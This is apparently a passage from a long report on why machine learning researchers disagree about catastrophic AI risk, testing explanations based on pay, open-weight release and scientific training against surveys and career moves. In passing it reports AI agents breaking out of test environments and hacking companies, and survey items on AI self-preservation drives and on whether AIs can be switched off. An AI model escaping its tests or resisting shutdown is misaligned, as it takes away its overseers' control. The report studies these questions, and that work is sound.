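The same difficulty affects the incentive explanation as a whole. If a researcher at OpenAI is calm about catastrophe, a critic can say that the researcher is protecting the product. If the researcher is alarmed, the critic can say that the researcher is advertising the product's power. Because the explanation fits either view, learning which one the researcher holds provides no evidence that money influenced it.

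Both charges could be true of different people, because people earn money in different ways. But anyone who makes either charge has to say in advance which interests push which people toward which view. Four comparisons would then test that claim.

| What to compare | If building AI makes people calm | If sounding the alarm pays |
|---|---|---|
| Employers | Company researchers are less concerned than academics | Staff are most concerned at companies that sell themselves on safety |
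| Shareholdings | Concern falls as a person's stake grows | Concern rises with the stake |
| Sources of grants | Concern falls after a grant from an AI company | Concern rises after a grant from a donor worried about catastrophe |
| Jobs | Concern rises after someone leaves a company and falls after someone joins one | Concern falls after someone leaves a safety organisation |

### Employers, shares and grants

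The large surveys show little difference in researchers' views by employer. In the AI Impacts survey, Grace and colleagues found a median estimate of 5% for an outcome as bad as extinction among both industry and academic respondents. Karanam also found little difference in the UCL survey. If company salaries made researchers much less worried, at least one of these surveys would probably show it.

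Comparisons between researchers in industry and academia could easily miss a smaller effect. Many people give round numbers such as 5% when asked for a probability, so two groups can share a median even if far more people in one of them say 30%. "Industry" also includes researchers at ordinary firms that use machine learning, who have little to lose if governments restrict the most advanced models. And academics have some of the same interests as industry researchers, because companies fund some of their research and hire many of their students.

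Surveys can also underrepresent industry researchers. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a survey sent to all 2,652 authors at two leading machine learning conferences, in which respondents were more likely than non-respondents to work in academia. The industry researchers who do respond to such surveys may not be typical. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports that, in a smaller set of interviews, researchers at frontier companies had thought much more than academics about AI automating its own development. This fits poorly with the idea that working at such a company makes people avoid such questions.

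No large survey of researchers seems to have asked about share ownership. The nearest thing to evidence is a remark by Samuel Marks, who leads a team at Anthropic that studies AI oversight. Speaking for himself, he wrote that among AI developers "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*). Senior employees usually own the most shares, and Anthropic was then preparing to go public at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion. If owning a large stake made people less concerned, Marks should have seen the opposite pattern.

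But this is one person's impression, and senior people differ from junior ones in more than wealth. They know more about unreleased models, and at Anthropic many of them joined when the company was small and worry about AI was a main reason to work there. The pattern also fits the theory that raising alarm is profitable, since senior staff gain most if warnings impress investors. The OpenAI share sale offered a better test, because researchers could have asked employees about risk before and after they sold a large part of their stake, and compared them with colleagues who kept their shares.

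The order of events in Evan Hubinger's career gives some evidence about whether grants and pay shape beliefs. Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Joe Benton, who worked under him, writes in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026) that Hubinger has worked on these problems for almost a decade, since long before language models made money. Donors already paid for some safety research then, but nobody could have chosen it to get shares in a trillion-dollar company.

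Bengio's concern also came before the government funding for his safety work, so that funding can't have caused it. He changed his mind in early 2023, founded a safety non-profit called LawZero in 2025, and wrote in October 2026 that Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to its work.

It could still help to keep the belief in place, as Ng's account of praise and consistency would predict. Bengio's public position has hardened. In 2023 he asked both sides for humility, and in 2026 he asked people to leave their employers. But in the meantime, AI agents had broken out of test environments and hacked real companies. His evidence and his rewards changed over the same years, so his case doesn't show how much each contributed.

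### What a signature costs

In July 2026, employees of frontier companies publicly warned of the risk by signing *Pacing the Frontier*. The statement asked the US government to "support an international effort" to develop "technical and governance tools" needed "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The number of signatories grew from 1,171 to 1,386 by September.

The signatories of this statement include Anthropic's chief executive and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, who probably have more money at stake than almost anyone else in the field. Working at a frontier company therefore does not make it impossible to admit the danger. It is harder to use the statement to test the weaker claim that such work makes people reluctant to admit danger when doing so would require a large sacrifice, because signing required little.

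Signing the statement did not commit anyone to slow down, give up shares or change what they work on. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed it, so their staff were agreeing with management when they signed. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company had helped shape the statement's language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, thought the companies' executives who signed were acting in bad faith. "It is their company. They could just stop," he wrote, in a reply quoted in The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* (2026). The signatories' answer, given in the statement, is that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone.

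The wording also made the letter easier to sign. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, praises it for asking only for preparation, avoiding words like "pause", and not spelling out how bad things could get. Nate Soares complained about the same vagueness, saying that a reader could take "emerging risks" to mean security breaches like the recent ones, while a signatory might mean the end of humanity.

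Signatories expressed widely different views in their comments. David Clyde, who trains models at OpenAI, was "quite afraid" of every path he could see without a negotiated slowdown in the near future. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not think the current pace was dangerous yet, and Nate Kratzer of Meta thought good outcomes were the most likely. A signature therefore gives very little information about a person's estimate of catastrophic risk. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that Peter Wildeford, who works on AI policy and had spoken to many signatories, said they "don't want a pause".

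Signing was risky for some people. On the day the statement came out, 267 of the 1,134 entries on the public list gave an employer but no name. Some of these people may value their privacy, but others presumably feared consequences if they were named. Swante Scholz of Google wrote under his own name that he worried his company was contributing to a race that makes catastrophe more likely. At Meta, 62 people had signed by the end of that day, including the chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao. The Next Web reports that on the same day Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, attacked rival companies' talk as "overwhelmingly filled with doom". Zhao's signature is better evidence of a sincere belief than a signature from someone whose employer had endorsed the text.

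Signing rates also varied by company. Mowshowitz reproduces a count by Andrew Trask, who divided each company's signatures by its number of employees on LinkedIn. About 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed, compared with 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google DeepMind. The figures are rough, and the people counted include recruiters and salespeople as well as researchers. But the prospect of wealth alone poorly explains the threefold difference between Anthropic and OpenAI, since both were preparing to sell shares to the public.

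The theory that alarm pays explains this difference better, because Anthropic's reputation rests on safety much more than OpenAI's does. Recruitment could produce the same difference, since people who already worry about AI are more likely to apply to a company known for worrying about it. To tell the two explanations apart, someone would need to know what the employees thought before they were hired.

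### Researchers who changed jobs

Job changes sometimes make it possible to compare a person's views under two employers. If a company job suppresses concern, the concern should appear after the person leaves. Concern that appears earlier may instead be the reason the person left.

Geoffrey Hinton left Google in May 2023, after about ten years there, and said he wanted to speak about the dangers of AI without having to consider how this would affect the company. He also said he used to think AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more, and that he no longer did. Leaving gave him more freedom to talk about his concerns, but he had formed them while still at Google. In March, he had told the broadcaster CBS that it was "not inconceivable" that AI could wipe out humanity.

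Hinton was 75 and could afford to leave Google, so we can infer little from his case about a researcher with a mortgage and shares that they can't sell yet. Meredith Whittaker, who had left Google in 2019 after a conflict with the company, called his warnings an "autumn-years redemption tour", a remark that VentureBeat repeated. A wish for redemption might explain a burst of interviews, but it less naturally explains why he was still giving warnings more than three years later, when he and Bengio joined 400 scientists in calling for an international AI regulator (Nichols, 2026, *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*).

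In 2023, when Yann LeCun was Meta's chief AI scientist, he told the BBC that the fear of AI taking over the world was "preposterously ridiculous". He left at the end of 2025 to start his own AI company and remains a sceptic, which counts against the idea that he was only repeating Meta's line. But he still has a financial interest in AI, and any pride in his career could still influence him, so a move to a job with no stake in AI would have been a better test.

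Some people who left frontier companies more recently were also worried before they left. Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years researching model training at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 and accused both companies of gambling with people's lives. He had signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July as an Anthropic employee. Benton, who left Anthropic's safety team for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI risks, had already been working on those risks.

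A job sometimes restricts what people say more than what they think. Daniel Kokotajlo (2026) says in *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* that he left OpenAI partly because he had lost confidence that it would behave responsibly and partly so that he could speak more freely. He and other current and former employees published a letter in 2024 that gave few details about their complaints, and Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* suggested that agreements with the company prevented them from saying more. After such a departure, a person's public statements would suddenly show more concern even if their private estimate of the risk had not changed. This is one reason to prefer anonymous surveys to press interviews.

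Moves in the other direction get less attention. Joe Carlsmith wrote his essay on catastrophic risk, which the researchers in Gates and Burns's study liked least, before he joined Anthropic. As an employee, he signed the July statement and, in place of a comment, linked to his own essay on restraining AI development for safety. He evidently still does not consider the danger negligible, despite working at a frontier company.

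None of these people changed jobs at random. Worried employees have a reason to leave, and reporters write about those who leave with a warning but not about those who grow calmer after joining a company. A fairer comparison would follow researchers who changed jobs for reasons unrelated to their views, such as the closure of their laboratory, and ask them privately about the risk before and after the move.

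Money might also affect whether researchers believe they should build AI themselves rather than leave it to less responsible rivals, which these comparisons do not test. Coxon said that people at Anthropic understand the risks well but are "locked in a race to get there first", on the theory that no rival would act as responsibly. Marks likewise said that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. Someone who accepts this theory can think AI could kill everyone and still work on it in good conscience, for a large salary. The theory may be correct, but a person in that position would like it to be true. Such motivated reasoning would help explain why concerned researchers stay at frontier companies, but not why other researchers put the risk near zero.

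## The view that warnings threaten open-source research

Warnings about AI also threaten the open publishing that many researchers value. Machine learning researchers routinely post their code, and some companies also release their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone can download, run and change a model with open weights. On this view, researchers attached to openness reject the claim that powerful AI could kill everyone because accepting it would make handing out copies look reckless.

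### What researchers get from open models

Open release makes results easier to check. A researcher studying a closed model usually has to query it through the company's interface, and the company can alter or withdraw the model before anyone repeats the work. Someone who has the weights can run the same model years later and examine its inner workings. Repeating the training also requires the code and data, which companies often don't release. The benefits therefore depend on how much a developer shares, as *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) points out.

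Universities and researchers in poorer countries can rarely afford to train a leading model, but they can adapt one somebody else has paid for. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes a model with 816 billion parameters that runs on two high-end Apple desktop computers. Open weights also limit the power a few developers have over everyone else. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* says they have the benefit of spreading the capacity to build, evaluate and govern AI beyond "a small set of powerful countries and labs".

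### Why the warnings seem to count against release

The main objection is that release is permanent. A company that finds a flaw in a closed model can fix it or switch the model off for everyone. Once the weights are public, nobody can recall every copy or make sure every copy gets safety updates, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025). *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) adds that users can remove a released model's safeguards, that its developer can't easily watch for misuse, and that later improvements can make it more capable than it was when tested. Its example is a model with expert knowledge of viruses, which could help unskilled people make a catastrophic biological weapon. If ten million people downloaded such a model and only one in a million wanted to commit mass murder, ten would-be murderers would have it.

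Even so, not every release is dangerous. The *International AI Safety Report* describes broad agreement that releases should be assessed by their marginal risk, meaning how much they raise or lower a danger compared with what closed models and other technologies already make possible. A model slightly better than those already free to download adds little risk, but the first free model that could design a pandemic virus would add a great deal. *Superintelligence Strategy* accepts that open weights can help safety research, but objects to promising to release weights regardless of the risk. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes several tiers of openness, chosen according to demonstrated safety.

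Researchers have often heard blunter warnings about open models, though. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) quotes one writer's claim that "open-source AI is uniquely dangerous" and notes that proposals to ban the release of sufficiently powerful models have circulated widely. Someone who relies on open models could reasonably conclude that people worried about catastrophe want to take those models away.

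### Identity, access and power

An open-source researcher might reject the warnings for three reasons, which people often confuse. One is that the warnings threaten the researcher's identity. Somebody who has spent twenty years giving software away, and considers this the ethical way to do science, now hears that it endangers humanity. The easiest way to keep thinking well of that work is to decide that the danger is imaginary. Bengio described feeling much the same temptation about his own research on neural networks.

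Access to model weights is a more practical concern. A ban would hurt a doctoral student whose thesis depends on downloaded weights, or a start-up that sells services built on them, even if neither felt any loyalty to open source.

Other researchers judge that concentrated control of AI is a greater danger than wide release. This is a claim about the world, not a motive, and they can hold it without thinking catastrophic risk is low. A researcher could put the chance of extinction at 10% and still oppose a ban on open weights because she thinks a ban would make things worse.

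Offering researchers free, permanent and complete access to closed models for research would help to separate concern about access from concern about power. Those who cared only about access should drop most of their objections, while those who cared about power should keep theirs, since the companies that own the models would still decide what everybody else could do. An experimenter could test whether identity or self-interest affects estimates of the risk itself by showing researchers the same evidence of danger with different proposed remedies. If researchers found the evidence weaker when the remedy was a ban on open weights than when it was money for open safety research, they would be judging it partly by its consequences for openness.

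### Is concentrated control the greater danger?

Mark Zuckerberg made the argument about power in August 2026. In Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026), he said he was "more worried about centralization" than about any of the specific risks that other people discuss. In Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, he proposed distributing superintelligence widely so that every person could direct it. Platformer observed that the essay's policy proposals "map neatly to Meta's commercial interests". That is a reason to be wary of Zuckerberg's claims, but academics with no models to sell make a similar argument, and it should be answered on its merits.

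The argument has some force. If one company or government controlled AI far more capable than anybody else's, others might never be able to resist it or correct its mistakes. That could be as hard to reverse as the release of a dangerous model. Keeping the weights secret also doesn't prevent the people who hold them from misusing them, and it makes flaws harder for outsiders to find.

But the argument assumes that whoever has the AI controls it. Wide distribution would stop a tyrant from holding the only copy, but if nobody can reliably control such a system, extra copies give it more opportunities to do harm. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 pause letter, told Fortune (2026) that Meta's path leads to "human replacement and disempowerment". He wants governments to help bring about a pause on advanced AI and favour "controllable AI tools" instead. ABC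 News' *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes open-source approach on AI as Meta releases latest model* (2026) reports that Zuckerberg does mention the possibility that "AI itself" could end up in control, but it is not obvious how giving everyone a copy would prevent that. A million well-meaning users may also be unable to stop one attacker who uses the same model to make a weapon, since a virus, for example, can spread faster than people can make and distribute a vaccine.

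The case for wide release therefore depends largely on whether AI will remain a tool. In Field's survey, 37% of experts agreed that future AIs will be tools without goals of their own. Someone who believes this will be concerned mainly with who controls the tool, so it makes sense for them to support wide release. Such a researcher supports openness partly because they doubt that humans will lose control of AI, whereas the identity explanation assumes that the support for openness leads to the doubt.

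### The Joint Statement

Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*, from October 2023, is the clearest public record of support for openness and has 1,821 signatures. The signatories include LeCun, Ng, Arvind Narayanan of Princeton, Stella Biderman of the open research group EleutherAI, and Joelle Pineau, then at Meta. They acknowledged that malicious people can abuse open models, but argued that the same is true of proprietary ones and that public scrutiny makes technology safer. They called it "naive at best, dangerous at worst" to think that tight proprietary control is the only protection against "society-scale harm".

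That sentence rejects a remedy and leaves open how likely the harm is. The signatories also said they disagreed among themselves about how to manage and release open models. One of them, Audrey Tang, then Taiwan's digital minister, had also signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, which calls for making it a global priority to reduce the risk of extinction from AI. Emad Mostaque also signed that statement while running Stability AI, which was known for releasing its image models openly. These examples show that a person can support openness and worry about extinction, though a minister and an executive aren't evidence of what researchers typically think.

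The names missing from the extinction statement fit the openness explanation better. The Decoder noted in May 2023 that LeCun and Meta were absent, and CIO Dive found nobody from Hugging Face, which hosts open models. But CIO Dive also found nobody from Amazon, which was not then known for open models. Comparing the two full lists name by name would show how far they overlap, though people have many reasons for not signing a letter.

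### What the surveys leave out

A survey that asked the same researchers about both open release and catastrophic risk would be much more informative, but there doesn't appear to be one. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* mentions a 2025 poll in which AI experts were split over banning future open models that people could use to create weapons of mass destruction. The split alone doesn't show whether opponents of a ban thought catastrophe was unlikely or thought a ban wouldn't prevent it.

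Field's questionnaire is indirect evidence about this view. Field used a language model to extract the main objections from 42 of Gates's interviews with AI researchers, and turned the top nine into the questionnaire's statements. None concerns open release. Gates held those interviews in early 2022, about a year before Meta shared its first Llama language model and well before most of the public argument over open weights. Rarer objections may have dropped out of the list, and people don't always state their real motives. Still, many researchers had other reasons for doubting the danger before anyone was seriously proposing to restrict their models. Loyalty to open source could have strengthened those doubts later, but it is less likely to have caused them.

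### Meta's changes of policy

Meta has changed its release policy several times, which allows a rough test of this explanation. If attachment to openness made its researchers sceptical, their concern should have risen when the company moved away from openness and fallen when it returned.

In February 2023 Meta offered Llama's weights to approved researchers, and a week later the weights leaked to the public. Meta made the weights of Llama 2 free to download that July. In 2024 Zuckerberg published a manifesto for open-source AI, arguing that most of the safety concerns about it were unfounded, Time reported. By July 2025 he was more cautious, writing in Meta's *Personal Superintelligence* that superintelligence would raise "novel safety concerns" and that the company would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". Around the same time, Meta hired a new research team and began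 to prioritize models that it could keep proprietary and charge for, according to The Nightly's *What you need to know from Mark Zuckerberg’s 6500-word vision*.

Meta partly reversed course in August 2026, when it released the weights of a small model, Muse Glimmer. On 12 October it announced its most capable models but kept their weights closed (Meta, *Muse Wonder*, 2026). Three days later it released the weights of the weaker Muse Spark Open, after extra safety training and tests for the most severe risks. Under the licence, users must accept a policy on permitted uses, and companies that make more than $20 million a month need a separate agreement (Lambert, *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, 2026).

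Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, said that the company generally keeps its most advanced technology closed for security and performance reasons (Kitson, 2026, *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*). This is in tension with Zuckerberg's argument about power, because if concentrated control is the greatest danger, the most capable model most needs to be distributed.

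Statements by Meta's researchers seem at first to fit the prediction. In December 2025, while the company was concentrating on closed models, *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, by two Meta researchers (Weston and Foerster, 2025), called AI that improves itself "fraught with danger" and recommended building AI that does research with people instead. Meta's chief scientist and dozens of colleagues signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026, shortly before the company returned to open weights.

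But the concern continued after that return. On 22 November, five weeks after the release of Muse Spark Open, Wang wrote that it was "hard to imagine" humanity keeping control over "fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems design better AI systems that then do the same. Giella (2026), in *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans*, also reports that Wang objected to people in the industry treating superintelligence as inevitable.

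Wang was already worried a few months before he joined Meta. In March 2025 he co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy*, which calls it irresponsible to release the weights of models capable of creating weapons of mass destruction. LeCun left Meta and remained a sceptic. The views of Meta's leading AI figures thus changed at least partly through sorting, in which a group's opinions shift because its members change, even if no individual changes their mind.

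Even if researchers' opinions had perfectly matched Meta's policy, the match would have been hard to interpret, because AI became far more capable over the same period and Meta's financial interests also changed. Private answers from the same Meta researchers in 2024, 2025 and 2026 would be better evidence than public statements from the few who spoke up.

### Researchers in China

Chinese companies lead in open weights, so they would be a useful comparison. In October 2026, Lambert counted more than twenty Chinese open-weight models that were better than the best Western ones, excluding two that American companies had just announced. If working on open models makes researchers dismiss catastrophic risk, the effect should show up at companies such as DeepSeek and Zhipu AI.

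At least four academics in China signed the Center for AI Safety's extinction statement, including Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University and Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, so a national culture of open release evidently doesn't prevent researchers from expressing concern. But their signatures are weak evidence of what the engineers who build and release the models think. A survey could compare those engineers with their peers at Chinese companies that keep their best models closed, so that differences between countries would not distort the result.

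## The view that scientific training makes researchers sceptical

Researchers value open publication partly because it lets other people check their results, and the same respect for checking could lead them directly to doubt warnings of catastrophe. On this view, scientific training teaches researchers to distrust claims that come without data, and the case for catastrophic risk has rested mostly on reasoning about machines that nobody has built. They would then discount even polite warnings, regardless of what they themselves stood to gain or lose.

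### A field that learned to distrust predictions

The computer scientist Conitzer (2016), in *Philosophy in the Face of Artificial Intelligence*, traces this caution to the history of AI. Research took off in the 1950s, when early programs did things that few people had expected of computers, and researchers made grand promises. But methods that worked on toy examples failed on real problems. AI's reputation in universities suffered, funders cut support, and the cycle later repeated. Floridi (2020) places the most significant of these slumps, known as AI winters, in the late 1970s and around 1990.

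According to Conitzer, researchers responded by becoming careful. Many people in machine learning no longer wanted to be thought of as AI researchers. Others turned to narrower problems, such as scheduling the observations of the Hubble Space Telescope, and won their peers' respect with better algorithms for established tasks. They also learned not to read too much into a single success. Chess programs, for example, beat the best human players with techniques that were little use for anything else, which suggested that playing chess well was not the hard part of intelligence.

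Conitzer saw this caution at a major AI conference in Phoenix in 2016, where the philosopher Nick Bostrom spoke about superintelligence. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, got supportive laughs when he pointed out that the talk contained no data, though he granted that the subject made this unavoidable. Thomas Dietterich, then president of the AAAI, doubted that an intelligence explosion would happen and asked what experiments could test the idea. Other people complained on social media that inviting Bostrom gave him undeserved credibility. According to the Future of Life Institute's *The AI Debate Must Stay Grounded in Reality* (2017), most AI researchers cared about short-term concerns but were averse to speculating about the long term.

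In *Facing AI extinction*, an April 2023 essay for New Scientist, Krueger also calls the main reasons for researchers' lack of concern "cultural and historical". By 2012, he writes, several rounds of hype had come to nothing, and most researchers had stopped asking what would happen if they succeeded in replicating human intelligence. When outsiders raised the question again, researchers were too quick to dismiss them as ignorant. Krueger had known the arguments before he entered the field, but assumed that researchers must have good reasons not to worry. If many newcomers assume the same, most researchers in a field can remain unconcerned even though few of them have examined the arguments.

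Some researchers may have concluded from past failures that long-range predictions about AI are unreliable, while others may have learned that making them is bad for one's reputation. Academics interviewed for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) described a reviewing culture that rewards criticism, and one said that anyone who raised the idea of an intelligence explosion risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Fear of ridicule would mainly affect what researchers say in public, so they should express more concern in anonymous surveys than under their own names.

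### Testing the historical explanation

The AI winters taught researchers to doubt that AI would soon succeed, but gave them no information about whether a successful AI would be safe. Someone can believe that human-level AI is a century away and also that it would be deadly when it came. The history is therefore a better explanation of why researchers ignored the question of risk than of why some who considered it put the risk near zero.

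Many of today's researchers also entered the field long after the last AI winter. If living through an AI winter made people sceptical, older researchers should be less concerned than younger ones. The evidence is mixed. In Gates's *Predicting research interest in AI alignment*, which draws on the 97 interviews from 2022, researchers who rejected the arguments for risk were perhaps a couple of years younger than those who accepted them. But in the AI Impacts survey from the same year, people early in their careers were somewhat more concerned. Hinton, Bengio and LeCun all worked on neural networks while most of the field dismissed the approach, yet they disagree about the risk.

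If scientific rigour produces scepticism, one might also expect the most successful scientists to be the most sceptical, but Gates found the reverse. Researchers who called the arguments invalid had a lower average h-index, a measure of how much a scientist has published and how often others cite it. Those who accepted the arguments tended to work at higher-ranked universities. The correlation was 0.37 among 67 researchers, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Gates looked at many relationships without correcting for the number of comparisons, so some of them will be flukes. Prestige is also a poor measure of rigour, and people at leading universities may simply know more people who worry about AI. Even so, the figures don't support the idea that better scientists are more dismissive.

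### Asilomar in 2017 and a meeting in 2026

If researchers were sceptical because they lacked evidence, they should have become less sceptical as AI improved. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) gives one man's impression of whether they did, based on a comparison of two meetings nine years apart.

One academic AI researcher remembers three groups at a 2017 meeting in Asilomar: people from the technology industry, academic AI researchers, and futurists. A woman sat down next to him and began by asking when he thought the intelligence explosion would happen. The futurists reasoned from very abstract frameworks, while the academics, with the AI winters in mind, preferred rigorous results to predictions.

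The second meeting, organised by the AI safety non-profit FAR.AI, took place in October 2026, and its main topic was arguably recursive self-improvement. Conitzer found people much harder to sort into groups. Academics were still a bit more cautious about the future, but AI could already do so much that discussing it took little speculation. For decades the lesson of AI research had been that methods work less well than people hope, but more recently, he writes, some have worked much better than anyone expected.

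This fits the idea that academics were waiting for evidence and changed their views when it came. But a safety organisation chose the guests in 2026, and academics who thought the subject silly had little reason to attend. This selection could have made the groups look more alike. Conitzer also mentions AI researchers who accept the evidence about capabilities and expect machines to surpass people at every cognitive task soon enough, yet show no visible alarm and seem to live as before.

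Conitzer still reasons like an experimentalist. To see how plausible recursive self-improvement is, he asked an AI model, as an ordinary user, to train the largest language model it could. It trained a small one from scratch without further help and, when he asked, found ways to improve it. The small model was poor, and he doesn't treat the exercise as proof that AI can design a more capable successor. But the exercise is a modest answer to Dietterich's question from 2016, because it gives people a way to test part of a speculative claim.

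At the October meeting, Conitzer's working group tried to list the conditions under which it would make sense to go ahead with recursive self-improvement. Proposals ranged from fixing weaknesses in computer security to preventing the resulting AI from taking over most of the universe with space probes. He thinks the answers varied so much because people were imagining different futures. They had agreed to discuss the subject because of the new evidence, but it was little help in predicting what would follow.

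### Engineering and philosophy

Scientific training may also influence which kinds of argument people find persuasive. In *More Is Different for AI*, the blog series that researchers liked best in Gates and Burns's study, Steinhardt (2022) contrasts two approaches to the risks of machine learning. The engineering approach is to start with existing systems and look for problems that are already serious or likely to get worse. The philosophical approach is to consider what extremely advanced systems would be like, using thought experiments that no present system could act out.

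Supporters of the engineering and philosophical approaches can agree on the danger that AI systems will pursue the wrong objective but disagree about how much it matters. An engineer might believe in the danger because of Facebook's recommendation system, and a philosopher because of a general argument about intelligent agents. The philosopher is more confident that the problem is big and thinks it could threaten humanity's existence. In Steinhardt's experience, committed engineers regard the philosophical approach as "fundamentally confused and ungrounded", while committed philosophers think most engineering work does little for long-term safety. He estimated that the typical machine learning researcher has about zero sympathy for the philosophical approach.

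Steinhardt started out mostly on the engineering side and came to think that engineers have engineering reasons to take thought experiments seriously. Machine learning systems have repeatedly shown new kinds of behaviour as they grew, which suggests that future systems will differ from present ones in important ways. Some failures might appear too quickly for anyone to study them first. He also thinks that philosophers underrate experiments, whose results carry over to later systems surprisingly well. If he is right, scientific training can lead to concern as easily as to scepticism, depending on what a person takes the data to show.

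Some very concerned people blame the field's calm on four habits of mind:

- Researchers confuse cautious predictions with cautious decisions. Someone planning a toll bridge is being cautious if they assume that few drivers will pay to use it, but the engineer who designs it is being cautious if they assume that far too many heavy trucks will cross at once. Likewise, expecting AI to have modest effects sounds careful, but relying on that expectation is a gamble.
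- They wait for a warning sign so clear that everybody will accept it, although the signs may stay debatable until it is too late.
- They assume that advanced AI will resemble the systems they already know.
- They think about extinction in the detached way that people think about myths, and don't picture the deaths of people they love.

The confusion about caution and the reliance on familiar systems could well come from scientific training. The other two habits are common among all kinds of people, so they can't explain why machine learning researchers in particular would be sceptical.

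The list also assumes that researchers regard extinction as a real possibility and respond to it badly. Many may instead never weigh that possibility, because they doubt that abstract arguments can establish much. When such a researcher writes "5%" on a questionnaire, it may be only because the question requires a number. That would help explain how so many people can give alarming numbers and carry on with their work.

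In the 2022 interviews, some researchers who did not want to work on alignment said they would first need to see examples of such risks in current systems (Shermohammed and Gates, 2023). Since then, AI models have hacked real systems, and Conitzer considers the danger to computer security undeniable. Interviewing the same people again would show whether the lack of examples was really their reason.

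### What Field's respondents knew and believed

The familiarity argument, a more specific version of this explanation, holds that researchers know machine learning well but are sceptical because they have never studied the arguments for catastrophic risk. Field tested it in a 2025 survey that measured both what experts knew and what they believed.

Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly researchers with papers at the NeurIPS conference, along with about 100 doctoral students and 20 professional contacts. He got 111 responses, a rate of about 10%. He recruited most of the safety researchers in the sample through the ERA fellowship in Cambridge, where he was working. Respondents rated their agreement with nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). "AGI" here means AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

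| Statement | All who agreed | Safety researchers (average) | Academics (average) | Industry (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Some AIs, now or later, may have welfare that we should care about | 57% | 4.29 | 3.29 | 3.21 |
| Existing kinds of machine learning can produce AGI | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
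| Catastrophic risks are generally overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn AIs off if they behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 17% | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

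Field found that people who expected AIs to remain tools also tended to think that the risks are overstated and that we can always turn off a misbehaving system. He calls this the "controllable tool" view of AI. In the opposing view, AI is an "uncontrollable agent" that will develop a drive to preserve itself, and researchers should be concerned about catastrophe. Respondents who wanted AGI soon leaned towards the "controllable tool" view, rating the statement about turning AIs off 3.4 on average, compared with 1.8 among those who never wanted anyone to build it.

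These clusters of beliefs don't necessarily correspond to two camps of people. Height, shoe size and arm length also go together, but most people are of middling size. Since 77% of respondents thought that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% thought that such risks are overstated, at least 20% must have thought both.

Academics and industry researchers gave similar answers to most of the statements. If the scepticism came from academic culture, academics should have agreed more strongly that the risks are overstated, but the industry average was slightly higher. The safety researchers' answers differed clearly from everyone else's on that statement and on the one about turning AIs off. But their average on whether drives for self-preservation will emerge was only about a third of a point higher.

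Field also asked how well respondents knew four ideas from AI safety. A third had never heard of the alignment problem or had only heard the name. The share was 58% for scalable oversight, meaning methods for supervising AI systems more capable than people, and 63% for instrumental convergence, the argument that agents with very different goals would all seek means such as resources and self-preservation. It was highest, at 77%, for coherent extrapolated volition, the proposal that AI should pursue what humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed.

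Well over a third of the respondents had come across the term "instrumental convergence", although the paper's abstract gives the figure as only 21%. In the detailed results, 21% is the share who knew the concept at least fairly well. About 16% more knew a little about it, and some of the remaining 63% had heard the name.

Respondents who knew more about instrumental convergence were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated. The correlation was −0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in people's answers. With 111 respondents, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.4, which is moderate, to −0.05, which is almost none. Field concluded that scepticism may come more from not knowing the safety literature than from disagreeing with it.

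### An experiment with four texts

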